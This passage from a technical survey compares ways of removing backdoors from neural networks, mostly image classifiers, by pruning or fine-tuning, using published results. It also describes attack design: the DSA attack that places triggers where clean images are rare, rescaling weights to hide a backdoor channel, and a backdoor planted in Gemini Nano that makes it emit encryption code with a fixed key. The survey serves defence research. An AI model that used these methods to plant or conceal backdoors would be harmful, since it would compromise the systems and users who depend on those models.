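α × L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) × max L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b)

L is the prediction error on clean images for weights w and biases b, and the maximum is over all allowed values of δ and ξ. The first term preserves accuracy, and the second lowers the mask of any neuron that could cause many errors when disturbed. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and deleted neurons whose mask fell below 0.2, without fine-tuning afterwards. ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, so the method has few values to learn, and 500 clean images were enough.

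A more thorough search for harmful changes can make the defence worse. Against a backdoor whose trigger is a pattern blended into the whole image, attack success fell to 0.5% when the search took one step but only to 31% when it took ten. Wu and Wang attribute this to the longer search making too many neurons look suspicious when the limit is as high as 0.4. The buyer could not detect the failure from accuracy, because the network with the surviving backdoor was slightly more accurate (94.3% against 93.4%).

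### Channels that magnify small changes

A trigger is often a small change to an image that produces a large change in the answer, so some channels probably magnify it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, measured this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. The exact value for a channel is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper limit:

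limit for channel k = σ(Wₖ) × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W of the previous layer)

Here σ(W) is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch its input, and Wₖ stands for the channel's own weights. The other terms describe the earlier layers and are the same for every channel in a layer, so channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) ignores them. It deletes any channel for which

σ(Wₖ) > μ + u × s

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of σ(Wₖ) within the layer. Zheng and colleagues set u to 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet. The calculation needs no images at all, and it took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor. To check the rule, they used the known trigger of a *BadNets* backdoor and found that the channels that reacted most to it usually had unusually high limits.

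The rule can only find a backdoor that sits in a few channels of a layer. Suppose 63 of a layer's 64 channels have a σ of 1 and a single backdoor channel has a σ of 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so with u = 3 the threshold is 1.78 and the rule deletes the backdoor channel. But if 16 channels have a σ of 3, the threshold rises to 4.1 and the rule deletes nothing.

An attacker who sets weights by hand could also disguise a single channel. Dividing a ReLU channel's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's answers unchanged but cuts the channel's σ to a tenth. But the larger outgoing weights might make channels in the next layer stand out instead. None of the attacks in the paper's main tests was designed to evade the rule.

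### Neurons exposed by unlearning

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, find suspects by first ruining the network's normal behaviour. Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) has three steps:

1. Change the weights w to maximise the error on a small clean dataset, max L(w), and stop when accuracy falls to chance.
2. Keep the damaged weights w′ fixed, give each channel a mask value m between 0 and 1, and choose the values that minimise the error on the same images, min L(m·w′).
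3. Return to the original network and delete the channels whose mask values fell close to zero.

The clean images contain no trigger, so the unlearning step mostly damages neurons that handle ordinary features. The damaged network then tends to classify every image as the attacker's target class. In the recovery step, masks can only turn channels down, and turning down those that favour the target class reduces errors effectively. This is probably why the backdoor's channels end up with low mask values, although Li and colleagues instead describe the recovery as reusing backdoor neurons to make up for lost features.

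Recovery without prior unlearning did not reduce attack success. Recovering individual weights instead of whole channels did not help much either, because it is flexible enough to largely reverse the damage from unlearning.

More clean data can also make RNP worse. When Li and colleagues used 5,000 images instead of 500, accuracy against some attacks dropped from nearly 90% to below 30%. They suspect that triggers covering the whole image resemble ordinary features, so that further unlearning makes RNP delete useful neurons. They also report that RNP works poorly when the attacker poisons 1% or less of the training data, and that it fails on lightweight networks such as EfficientNet.

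### What the three methods reported

The next table gives the average results each paper reported for its own method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because later tests of the same methods gave worse results.

| Method | Year | Clean images needed | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 2021 | 500 | 97.6% | 1.2% | 1.5 points |
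| CLP | 2022 | None | 98.7% | 2.8% | 0.7 points |
| RNP | 2023 | 500 | 96.3% | 5.0% | 1.4 points |

On Tiny ImageNet, CLP lowered attack success from 97.5% to 1.9% and accuracy by 1.0 point.

After ANP, attacks still succeeded 18% of the time on average in tests by Zheng and colleagues, and 14% in tests by Li and colleagues. The two groups tested different attacks, and they may also have tuned ANP, a rival's method, with different degrees of care. One attack, feature collision, gives triggered images much the same internal representation as clean ones. It still worked on 75% of images after ANP and on 2% after RNP.

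Li and colleagues also built two attacks to resist their own method, RNP. One trained the backdoored network to imitate a clean network's activity, and the other altered the neurons that RNP had identified and then fine-tuned the network. RNP reduced the attacks' success rates to 13% and 18% but did not eliminate either attack.

### Subnetworks that keep the backdoor

Deleting a network's smallest individual weights can destroy its normal abilities before it destroys the backdoor. In *Quarantine*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on poisoned data, then repeatedly deleted the smallest 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and trained again. Accuracy and attack success both stayed near their original levels until they had removed about 90% of the weights.

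Beyond 99% pruning, clean accuracy and the trigger's success rate diverged. In one small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 11.4%, close to chance for ten classes, but the trigger still worked 94.5% of the time. A buyer who pruned this way and stopped when accuracy fell would have kept the whole backdoor. Her situation would be easier than the experiment, though, because she would fine-tune on clean data, while the experiment retrained the network on poisoned data, which kept teaching it the trigger.

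Chen and colleagues used such subnetworks to recover the trigger. They first had to find the level of pruning at which the backdoor was most isolated. At each level, they trained the subnetwork for ten more steps and then blended its weights from before and after this training in different proportions. They scored each level as follows:

score = highest error of any blend − average error of the two unblended versions

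The score peaked where attack success was high and clean accuracy was near chance. They then searched, for each class in turn, for the smallest patch that would make this subnetwork choose that class. A patched image is

x′ = (1 − z)·x + z·δ

where z marks the pixels to cover and δ gives their new values. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

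The search worked even when the starting images were random noise. For a coloured patch, the recovered trigger succeeded on 99.6% of test images, compared with 48.0% when the same search used the full network. For correctly labelled poison, the figures were 99.8% and 9.6%. The subnetwork has lost most of its ordinary abilities, which presumably leaves the search fewer ways to change an answer without using the backdoor.

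Few buyers could follow this procedure, because it requires the poisoned training set. Even a buyer who supplied the data has only her own clean copy. Removing 99% of the weights takes 21 rounds of pruning and retraining if each round removes 20% of those remaining, although pruning only once also produced usable subnetworks. In two of ten runs on unpoisoned data, the score falsely indicated a backdoor.

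### Two opposite masks

Trigger recovery and pruning can also be combined using only clean images. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) learns a mask meant to remove the backdoor and keep normal behaviour, and an inverse mask meant to do the opposite. The method uses the network under the inverse mask to help synthesise triggers, and uses these triggers to improve both masks.

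Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The number a decides which mask keeps the channel, and s decides whether both do:

mask = sigmoid(k(a − 0.5)) + s × sigmoid(k(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = sigmoid(k(0.5 − a)) + s × sigmoid(k(a − 0.5))

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With k set to 20, as in the experiments, it acts almost like a switch:

| Intended role of the channel | a | s | Mask | Inverse mask |
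|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal behaviour only | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backdoor only | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | Any value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Most channels belong to the shared group. If none were shared, the two masks would have to split the network into two separate networks, each with working connections from input to output. In the tests, at most 13% of channels were eligible for removal by either mask.

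Learning the masks is a two-level optimisation, in which one problem is solved inside another. The method compares two sets of predictions by multiplying their probabilities class by class and summing the products. If the sum is d, the agreement loss A is −log d and the disagreement loss D is −log(1 − d). For two classes, predictions of 0.9/0.1 and 0.8/0.2 give d = 0.74, while 0.9/0.1 and 0.2/0.8 give d = 0.26.

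Training starts by finding masks for which the masked network agrees with the original on clean images and the inverse-masked network disagrees. The inner problem then looks for a change δ to each clean image x that minimises:

D(f(x + δ), f(x)) + A(f(x + δ), f_inverse(x + δ))

The change must therefore alter the original network's answer and have the same effect on the inverse-masked network. The inverse-masked network lacks the channels most important for normal behaviour, so the change has to work through the remaining channels, which should include those the backdoor uses. The result is a synthetic trigger for each image.

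The outer problem adjusts the masks to minimise:

A(f_mask(x), f(x)) + A(f_mask(x + δ), f(x)) + D(f_inverse(x), f(x)) + D(f_inverse(x + δ), f(x)) + A(f(x + δ), f_inverse(x + δ)) + λ × average s

The first two terms make the masked network give the original answer with or without the synthetic trigger. The next three keep the inverse-masked network bad at the normal task and vulnerable to the trigger. As written, the last term pushes s towards 0, which makes more channels eligible for deletion, although Dunnett and colleagues say it prevents excessive pruning. The method then synthesises new triggers for the updated masks and repeats the process.

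The synthetic triggers seem to find the backdoor. In most tests, they pushed images into the attacker's target class more often than chance, and the repair worked better when they did so more often. The buyer can't use this as a check, because she doesn't know the target class.

### Invertible masks against pruning and fine-tuning

Dunnett and colleagues tested 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate, with 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class for the repair. The table gives medians for some of the methods. FT-SAM and SAU are fine-tuning defences. "Accuracy lost" is the percentage of the original clean accuracy that the repair removed. The recovery gap is how far accuracy on triggered images remained below the original clean accuracy, as a percentage of that original accuracy.

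| Images per class | Measure | Fine-pruning | ANP | RNP | Invertible masks | FT-SAM | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Attack success | 29.5% | 51.4% | 71.1% | 5.6% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| 2 | Accuracy lost | 3.2% | 0% | 0% | 17.3% | 19.0% | 23.5% |
| 2 | Recovery gap | 66.5% | 65.8% | 90.2% | 38.9% | 55.3% | 57.7% |
| 10 | Attack success | 6.0% | 25.2% | 80.6% | 4.7% | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| 10 | Accuracy lost | 6.2% | 0% | 0% | 9.8% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
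| 10 | Recovery gap | 56.1% | 58.5% | 93.3% | 28.5% | 33.7% | 42.1% |
| 100 | Attack success | 12.4% | 16.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| 100 | Accuracy lost | 0.4% | 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| 100 | Recovery gap | 36.7% | 56.9% | 89.6% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 37.1% |

Invertible masks had the lowest median attack success of the seven pruning methods tested, at every amount of data. They were also much better at restoring correct answers. For a network that was originally 90% accurate, a recovery gap of 21.2% means it classifies about 71% of triggered images correctly. The masks' loss of accuracy was 6.5%, against 0.4% for fine-pruning, a substantial difference that Dunnett and colleagues call marginal. With two images per class, the loss was 17.3%.

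How FT-SAM, a fine-tuning method, compares with invertible masks depends on how much clean data the buyer has. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM had better medians for accuracy, attack success and correct answers restored on triggered images. With ten per class, FT-SAM preserved accuracy better, but invertible masks restored more answers. With two per class, invertible masks lost slightly less accuracy and restored more answers, but FT-SAM left attack success one point lower.

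Median attack success after RNP was about 80%, far above the 5% in its original paper. The choice of tests probably explains part of the gap. A third of them used a poisoning rate of 1%, and half used EfficientNet or MobileNet, so two thirds involved at least one of the conditions under which Li and colleagues had reported trouble. The median accuracy loss of zero also suggests that RNP often deleted very little, and a less cautious threshold might have given different results.

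Invertible masks also had serious failures. On ImageNette, which has larger photographs, *BadNets* attacks on MobileNet still succeeded 63% to 92% of the time after masking, although the paper says that performance there closely matches the other datasets. In a preliminary test on vision transformers, the masks nearly eliminated two kinds of backdoor, but input-aware triggers, which differ from image to image, still worked on at least 67% of traffic signs.

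The result can also depend on a setting, λ, that the buyer has no way to tune. On a ResNet trained on traffic signs, attack success for the input-aware trigger was 1.1% with λ at its default of 10, 52% at 15 and 88% at 20. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so a buyer who chose the wrong value would probably not notice.

An attacker who can query the repaired network may be able to reactivate the backdoor by adjusting the trigger. In ten tests on traffic signs, these attacks succeeded on average 60% of the time against networks repaired with invertible masks, 61% with FT-SAM and 40% with SAU. The attacker had unlimited queries and optimised a separate change for each image, a method that can also fool many networks that never had a backdoor. The published comparison doesn't include such a network, so it doesn't show how much of the success came from the old backdoor.

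### Triggers placed where clean images are rare

Most of these searches, though not CLP, start from clean images, so an attacker has a reason to put the backdoor where clean images provide little information. Wang, Li and Wong (2026) designed the Density-aware Sample-specific Attack (*DSA*) to do this. The attacker changes only the training data, using a generator network to add a different faint pattern to each poisoned image and then giving the image the target label. The pattern changes no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

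The design follows from what an ideal classifier would learn from poisoned data. Let ρ be the share of poisoned images, p(x) how common an image x is among clean images, q(x) how common it is among triggered ones, and c(x) the probability that an honest classifier gives x the target class. The poisoned classifier's probability for the target class is then:

[(1 − ρ) × p(x) × c(x) + ρ × q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) × p(x) + ρ × q(x)]

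Suppose ρ is 1% and a classifier trained without poison would never choose the target class for x. If x is equally common among clean and triggered images, the probability of the target class given x is 1%. If x is 1,000 times rarer among clean images, the probability is 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01) = 91%. Moving triggered images away from clean ones therefore makes the attack work with little poison while leaving answers on ordinary images almost unchanged.

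The attack alternates between estimating the ratio p/q for the current triggers and adjusting the generator to produce better ones. This took 162 minutes on CIFAR-10, and the attacker could then reuse the generator against other networks.

Wang and colleagues tested two pruning defences against the DSA attack on CIFAR-10. Under fine-pruning, the attack kept working until nearly all 512 channels were gone, and by then clean accuracy had collapsed too. RNP deleted no neurons or almost none at any threshold, leaving attack success at 100% and clean accuracy at 95%. Against every other attack tested, RNP succeeded once the threshold reached 0.3. The 95% doesn't match the paper's tables, which put clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 91% before any defence, so the pruning test may have used a different training set-up.

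Wang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is spread across the entire network. The fine-pruning result supports only part of this, since that method prunes only one layer, starting with the least active channels. The RNP result is stronger evidence, but it shows only that unlearning and recovery did not single out any channels.

A backdoor that relies on a rare combination of features could use only ordinary neurons. Suppose clean images activate neuron A or neuron B but almost never both, and triggered images activate both. Each neuron adds 2 to the score of the target class, and the correct class scores 3. The target class then scores higher only on triggered images. Each neuron is active on some clean images, and deleting either would damage normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues do not examine individual neurons in this way, so this is only a possible explanation for why the backdoor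 is hard to separate.

Fine-tuning did better than pruning but rarely removed the backdoor. The defender had clean data equal to 2% of the training set and tried three methods from earlier work. FE-tuning retrains part of the network, and FT-init resets the final layer before retraining everything. Wang and colleagues consider the third method, feature shift tuning (FST), the strongest. The table shows attack success when the attacker poisoned 5% of the data. The last column gives the highest result among six other attacks.

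| Images | DSA: untreated | After FE-tuning | After FT-init | After FST | Best other attack after FST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 32.7% | 99.0% | 100% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 75.1% | 99.9% | 87.8% | 13.8% |
| GTSRB | 99.1% | 74.8% | 69.1% | 52.3% | 0.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100% | 60.3% | 79.2% | 55.8% | 6.8% |

With less poison, attack success after FST ranged from 31.5% to 100%. Across all datasets and poisoning rates, DSA was 30 to 100 points ahead of the next attack under FST, a wider range than the 50 to 85 points the paper claims. DSA was not always the most persistent attack under the other two methods. On traffic signs with 5% poison, SSBA, an older attack that also gives each image its own trigger, kept 90.1% success after FE-tuning and 88.4% after FT-init.

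DSA's persistence depends partly on the honest classifier that the attacker uses to design the triggers. When Wang and colleagues replaced a classifier of 1.2 million weights with one of 262,000, the attack still worked more than 99% of the time before any defence. But FE-tuning then reduced its success rate to 12.9%, compared with 78.7% when the larger classifier was used, and FST reduced it to 43.9%, compared with 87.1%.

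Methods for detecting attacks did not reveal DSA. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that sends many images to one class, did not flag the networks, probably because DSA has no common pattern. STRIP, which overlays other images on an input and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable, could not distinguish triggered inputs from clean ones. Maps of the image regions that influenced each prediction also looked normal.

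The most effective defence against DSA on CIFAR-10 was SampDetox, which treats suspicious samples before training. It reduced attack success to 17% with clean accuracy at 90%, but a buyer who receives a finished model cannot treat the samples before training.

Wang and colleagues did not test DSA against ANP, CLP or invertible masks. Testing it against CLP would be especially informative because CLP uses only the weights, so a shortage of clean images near the triggers would not affect it. Invertible masks might also do better than RNP, since their synthetic triggers can move images into regions where clean data are rare.

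## Fine-tuning and unlearning compared with pruning

Pruning works only if the buyer can find the neurons that carry the backdoor and the network still works without them. She could instead use the same weights and clean images to retrain the whole network, without choosing any neurons. However, clean images never activate the backdoor, so training on them may change it little. Most repairs of this kind therefore modify ordinary fine-tuning to force the network to change.

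### When plain fine-tuning fails

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, fine-tuned a backdoored network for 100 epochs on 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, 5% of the training set. The trigger was a picture blended faintly into the whole image. Attack success fell only from 97.7% to 82.2%, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.5%. The network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were small and the weights hardly changed. The gradients were no larger for neurons that reacted strongly to the trigger than for the others.

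Fine-tuning also works less well when the attacker poisons less of the training data. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning removed backdoors when at least 10% of the data was poisoned but usually failed at lower rates. The same was true of linear probing, which retrains only the final layer. In eight tests with 0.5% or 1% of the data poisoned, attack success averaged 89.9% before repair, 90.9% after linear probing and 74.4% after fine-tuning.

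Min and colleagues explain this by plotting the outputs of the last hidden layer. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, triggered images formed their own cluster, which a retrained final layer could stop assigning to the target class. At 1%, triggered images lay among clean images of the target class, so the final layer could not separate them. An attacker who poisons less data therefore leaves fewer doctored images to find and a backdoor that is harder to remove.

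### Fine-tuning that forces a larger change

Min and colleagues designed feature shift tuning (FST) to move the triggered images away from the target class. It resets the final layer to random weights, then trains the whole network to minimise:

loss = prediction error + α × (w · w₀)

Here w stands for the final layer's new weights, w₀ for its original ones, and the dot for the sum of the products of corresponding weights. If the original weights are 3 and 1, new weights of 3 and 1 give a sum of 10, while 1 and −3 give 0. The penalty pushes the final layer away from its old weights, and the earlier layers have to change to keep the predictions correct. After each step, the method rescales w to the original overall size. Otherwise, training could keep lowering the loss by making the weights larger in the opposite direction.

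FST needs little data or computation. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 1,000 clean images for ten epochs, which is about 0.2% of the image passes in the original training. In 19 tests, attack success averaged 0.5% after repair, and accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.1%. Even with 50 images, overall attack success stayed below 2%. Accuracy fell more, by 5.6 points, for a large pretrained network on Tiny ImageNet.

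Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) left average attack success at 7.9% and accuracy at 90.6% in the same CIFAR-10 tests. Most of that 7.9% came from one case in which the attack still worked 98% of the time. The comparison favored ANP because the researchers chose its pruning threshold partly based on attack success, which a buyer cannot measure.

FT-SAM, the method of Zhu and colleagues, instead disturbs the weights during fine-tuning. SAM stands for sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that still work well after small changes:

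minimise over w: the maximum over ε of L(w + ε)

At each step, the method finds the small change to the weights that most increases the prediction error on clean images. It then calculates the slope of the error for each changed weight and uses these slopes to update the original weights. The size of the temporary change to each weight is proportional to the slope multiplied by the square of the weight. With equal slopes, a weight of 2 moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.2. Zhu and colleagues chose this rule because neurons with large weights tended to react most to the trigger.

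Like FT-SAM, ANP perturbs neurons to find the ones that cause errors, but ANP prunes those neurons, while FT-SAM retrains them. Each FT-SAM step computes the gradient twice, so it takes about twice as much computation as a step of plain fine-tuning.

### Reconstructing a trigger and unlearning it

If the buyer can reconstruct the trigger, she can add it to clean images, keep their correct labels and train the network to ignore it. Neural Cleanse takes this approach, searching for a trigger one class at a time. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* that this search takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. Neural Cleanse also assumes that the attacker has targeted only a few classes.

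Their own method, I-BAU, does not need to know the target class. It solves:

minimise over θ: the maximum over δ of the average L(f(x + δ), y)

θ is the network's weights, and δ is a pattern of limited size that the method adds to every clean image x. The inner problem finds the pattern that causes the most errors, and the outer problem changes the weights so that the images still receive their correct labels y. Using one pattern for all images makes it resemble a trigger.

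Alternating between finding the most harmful pattern and updating the weights gave erratic results over 20 runs. Changing the weights also changes the most harmful pattern, so I-BAU includes an estimate of that effect in each update. I-BAU still worked with only 100 clean images, and against attacks with one target class it was more than 13 times as fast as the next fastest method.

Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) looks for a separate change to each image that makes the original network and the network being repaired give the same wrong answer. It then trains the network being repaired to answer correctly, or at least differently from the original, though a different answer may still be wrong. In one test in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (2023), SAU reduced the success of a *BadNets* attack to 0%, so the trigger no longer produced the attacker's chosen answer. The trigger still caused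 errors, however, and the repaired network classified only 6.3% of triggered images correctly, compared with 40.0% of clean ones.

Zhu and colleagues compared several of these methods with pruning, giving each one 5% of the training data. The table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and eight on Tiny ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Attack success | Tiny ImageNet: accuracy | Attack success |
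|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.7% | 56.4% | 89.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 91.8% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 41.8% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.1% | 21.7% | 48.2% | 21.0% |
| ANP | 90.8% | 30.1% | 42.3% | 14.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 87.9% | 63.4% | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| I-BAU | 88.2% | 5.7% | 52.4% | 60.5% |
| FT-SAM | 92.1% | 2.5% | 52.2% | 1.2% |

FT-SAM weakened the attacks most on both datasets, and on Tiny ImageNet it reduced accuracy far less than either form of pruning did. I-BAU did well on CIFAR-10 but failed on Tiny ImageNet, perhaps because larger images make it harder to search for a harmful pattern. Neural Cleanse barely changed the network for four of the ten CIFAR-10 attacks, presumably because it found no trigger to unlearn.

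The apparent gains in accuracy on CIFAR-10 come from two attacks that used correctly labelled poison and had already lowered the networks' accuracy to about 84.5%. Against the other eight attacks, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average, FT-SAM by 0.5 and fine-pruning by 0.4.

### Estimating the trigger's effect inside the network

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger if she can estimate how the trigger changes the network's activations. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) estimate this change in the last hidden layer, which combines the effects of earlier layers.

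For each class k, their method finds the smallest shift s that would make the final layer choose k for every clean image:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (h + s) ≥ 0

The condition applies to every clean image and every other class j. The vector h holds the image's values in the last hidden layer, and w_k and w_j are the final layer's weights for the two classes. (The full condition also includes the final layer's biases if they are not zero.)

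Suppose there are two hidden values, the score for "cat" and the score for "dog". One cat image scores 3 and 1, and another scores 5 and 1. A shift that turns both into dogs must close the larger gap, which is 4. The smallest such shift is −2 for the first value and +2 for the second, with a length of about 2.8. The calculation stays small because only the image that is hardest to change matters.

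A backdoor makes the attacker's target class unusually easy to reach, so the shift needed to reach it should be short. The method standardises the shift lengths by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. On CIFAR-10, it flags any class that scores below −2. The lowest score was −1.48 in a clean network. In the six backdoored networks, the lowest score was between −2.35 and −2.92 and always belonged to the true target class.

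This test would work poorly against attacks with several target classes. If three of ten classes had equally short shifts and the other seven had equal longer ones, each of the three would score −√(7/3), or about −1.53, and the test would flag none of them. Iwahana and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. An ablation that skipped the test and used the shifts of all classes in turn still reduced attack success on CIFAR-10 to 4.7% on average, so this version might help against such attacks.

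The repair fine-tunes the network on two sets of values, the ordinary ones and the shifted ones, both with the correct labels:

loss = L(h, y) + β × L(h + s, y)

Iwahana and colleagues ran it for 50 epochs with 5% of the training data. They compared it with other methods on ResNet-18, using six attacks that each poisoned 10% of the data.

| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Attack success | GTSRB: accuracy | Attack success |
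|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 99.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.5% | 19.6% | 94.8% | 65.4% |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 75.7% | 29.3% | 80.8% | 52.0% |
| ANP | 89.9% | 49.3% | 84.2% | 59.4% |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 93.6% | 62.7% | 87.6% | 14.5% |
| FT-SAM | 92.9% | 2.0% | 94.6% | 34.1% |
| SAU | 90.0% | 1.1% | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| FST | 93.4% | 39.9% | 89.7% | 35.5% |
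| Reconstructed shift | 92.2% | 2.4% | 93.9% | 2.4% |

The new method did well on both datasets but was not always the best. FT-SAM was slightly better on CIFAR-10, and SAU weakened the attacks more on both datasets but also lowered accuracy more. On Tiny ImageNet, the new method reduced average attack success to 0.4% and accuracy from 62.2% to 58.9%.

The buyer may not match these results, because Iwahana and colleagues chose β for each dataset partly by looking at attack success. On traffic signs, some backdoors survived until β reached 2, compared with 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet. When the clean data was 1% of the training data instead of 5%, accuracy on traffic signs fell to 70.2%, although no attack survived.

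The average of 39.9% for FST is far above the 0.5% that Min and colleagues reported. One *BadNets* attack with a sunflower trigger still worked every time after FST. Min and colleagues used a checkerboard patch, and the training set-ups also differed, so the cause of the difference in results is unclear. The density-aware attack had also survived FST in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

Fine-pruning also left the sunflower backdoor intact, but in this study it removed only 20% of the neurons. Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% of a layer before their backdoors failed.

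### Backdoors that return after pruning

Iwahana and colleagues also used the reconstructed shift to choose neurons for pruning, so we can compare pruning and fine-tuning when both use the same information about the backdoor. They tested pruning alone and pruning followed by plain fine-tuning. The table shows attack success in some of these tests. The Trojan attack adds a small picture to the image, Blend adds a faint picture over the whole image, and Lira learns a nearly invisible trigger.

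| Images | Attack | Pruning alone | Pruning, then fine-tuning | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 37.74% | 100% | 10.88% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trojan | 69.89% | 97.86% | 0.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lira | 87.60% | 26.02% | 0.11% |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 0.30% | 98.81% | 6.78% |
| GTSRB | Blend | 56.08% | 81.07% | 7.06% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Lira | 68.37% | 0.15% | 0.02% |

Pruning remained unreliable even with better information about the backdoor. One reason may be that a trigger can lower some neurons' outputs as well as raise others. In the cat and dog example, half of the shift lowers the "cat" value, and deleting that neuron would make the value permanently low. The full method can instead adjust the weights until the shift no longer changes the answer.

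Fine-tuning after pruning raised attack success in seven of the twelve tests on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB and lowered it in the other five. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced average attack success from 16.8% to 0.2%, slightly below the full method's 0.4%. Iwahana and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Zhu and colleagues found the same problem in 2023. Fine-tuning after ANP raised the success rate of an attack with a low-frequency trigger from 26.4% to 63.3% and that of SSBA from 16.2% to 35.5%, but lowered that of the wave-pattern attack SIG from 97.2% to 0.1%. When they used FT-SAM instead of plain fine-tuning, all three attacks had success rates of about 4% or less.

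Fine-tuning may revive a backdoor by strengthening the backdoor neurons that pruning missed. Suppose the trigger activates ten neurons, each of which adds 1 to the target class's score, and the target class wins if they add more than 3 in total. If pruning deletes eight of them, the other two add only 2, and the attack fails. If fine-tuning then doubles the weights of those two neurons to recover accuracy, they add 4 and the attack works again.

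The *BadNets* result on CIFAR-10 fits this account, since pruning lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 88.9% and fine-tuning restored it to 93.7%. But on traffic signs, fine-tuning recovered only 0.6 points of accuracy while attack success rose from 0.3% to 98.8%. A more likely explanation for this is that the earlier layers still detected the trigger, and a small change to the weights was enough to reconnect them to the target class.

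A low attack success rate after pruning is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song et al.) cites two 2024 studies in which repaired networks kept dormant backdoors that could quickly return.

The buyer cannot see the backdoor return, because accuracy improves at the same time. Unlike plain fine-tuning, the full method guards against the backdoor's return by penalising the network whenever the reconstructed shift still changes an answer.

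### A backdoor removed from a small language model

Plain fine-tuning removed backdoors from a small language model. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in the 1.8-billion-weight version of Google's Gemini Nano. They took 1,000 programming examples, replaced a fifth of them with the same request for encryption code and a malicious answer, and fine-tuned the model on the result. The answer contained a fixed encryption key, so an attacker who knew the key could read anything the code encrypted.

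The researchers planted the backdoor with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that are added to them. With larger matrices, the model reproduced keys of up to 100 characters exactly. After further fine-tuning on harmless programming examples, no part of any key appeared in its answers, even though those examples did not include the trigger.

The model had also become very unlikely to produce the malicious answer by chance. For the 100-character key and the largest matrices, the perplexity of that answer rose from 1.04 to 1,090. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability the model gives each token (a word or part of one), so this probability fell from about 96% to about 0.1%.

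The result applies to a narrow kind of backdoor. A random key is easier to remove than a general habit, and the test would not have detected it if the model had started writing insecure code with a different key. The original weights had never contained the backdoor, so one planted during the main training might last longer. Lin and colleagues contrast their result with Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 experiments, in which backdoors survived safety training. They suggest their own backdoor was easier to remove because it was unlike the harmless data used for the repair.

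Lin and colleagues do not report how well the repaired model wrote ordinary code, and they did not try pruning. Their experiment shows that a buyer may be able to remove a backdoor of this kind without finding the trigger, but not that fine-tuning is better than pruning for language models.

### Losses hidden by overall accuracy

Most of the comparisons above measure the harm from a repair by the change in overall accuracy. Song and colleagues point out that this can hide large losses in individual classes. If every class has the same number of test images, the change in overall accuracy is the average of the changes in the classes, so gains in some can cancel out losses in others. A 50-point loss in one class lowers the average by 5 points with ten classes and by 0.5 points with 100.

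The following invented example has 100 test images of each sign and shows how many the network classifies correctly.

| Sign | Before repair | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 90 | 89 | 60 |
| Give way | 80 | 81 | 90 |
| Speed limit | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| No entry | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |

Both repairs leave overall accuracy unchanged, but after pruning the network misclassifies at least 30 stop signs that it used to recognise. There could be more new errors, because the ten extra correct answers for "give way" could come from 15 signs that the network now gets right and five that it now gets wrong. Song and colleagues measure losses by class, so their method would reveal the problem with stop signs but not those five errors. To find them, the buyer would have to compare the network's answers before and after pruning, image by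 image.

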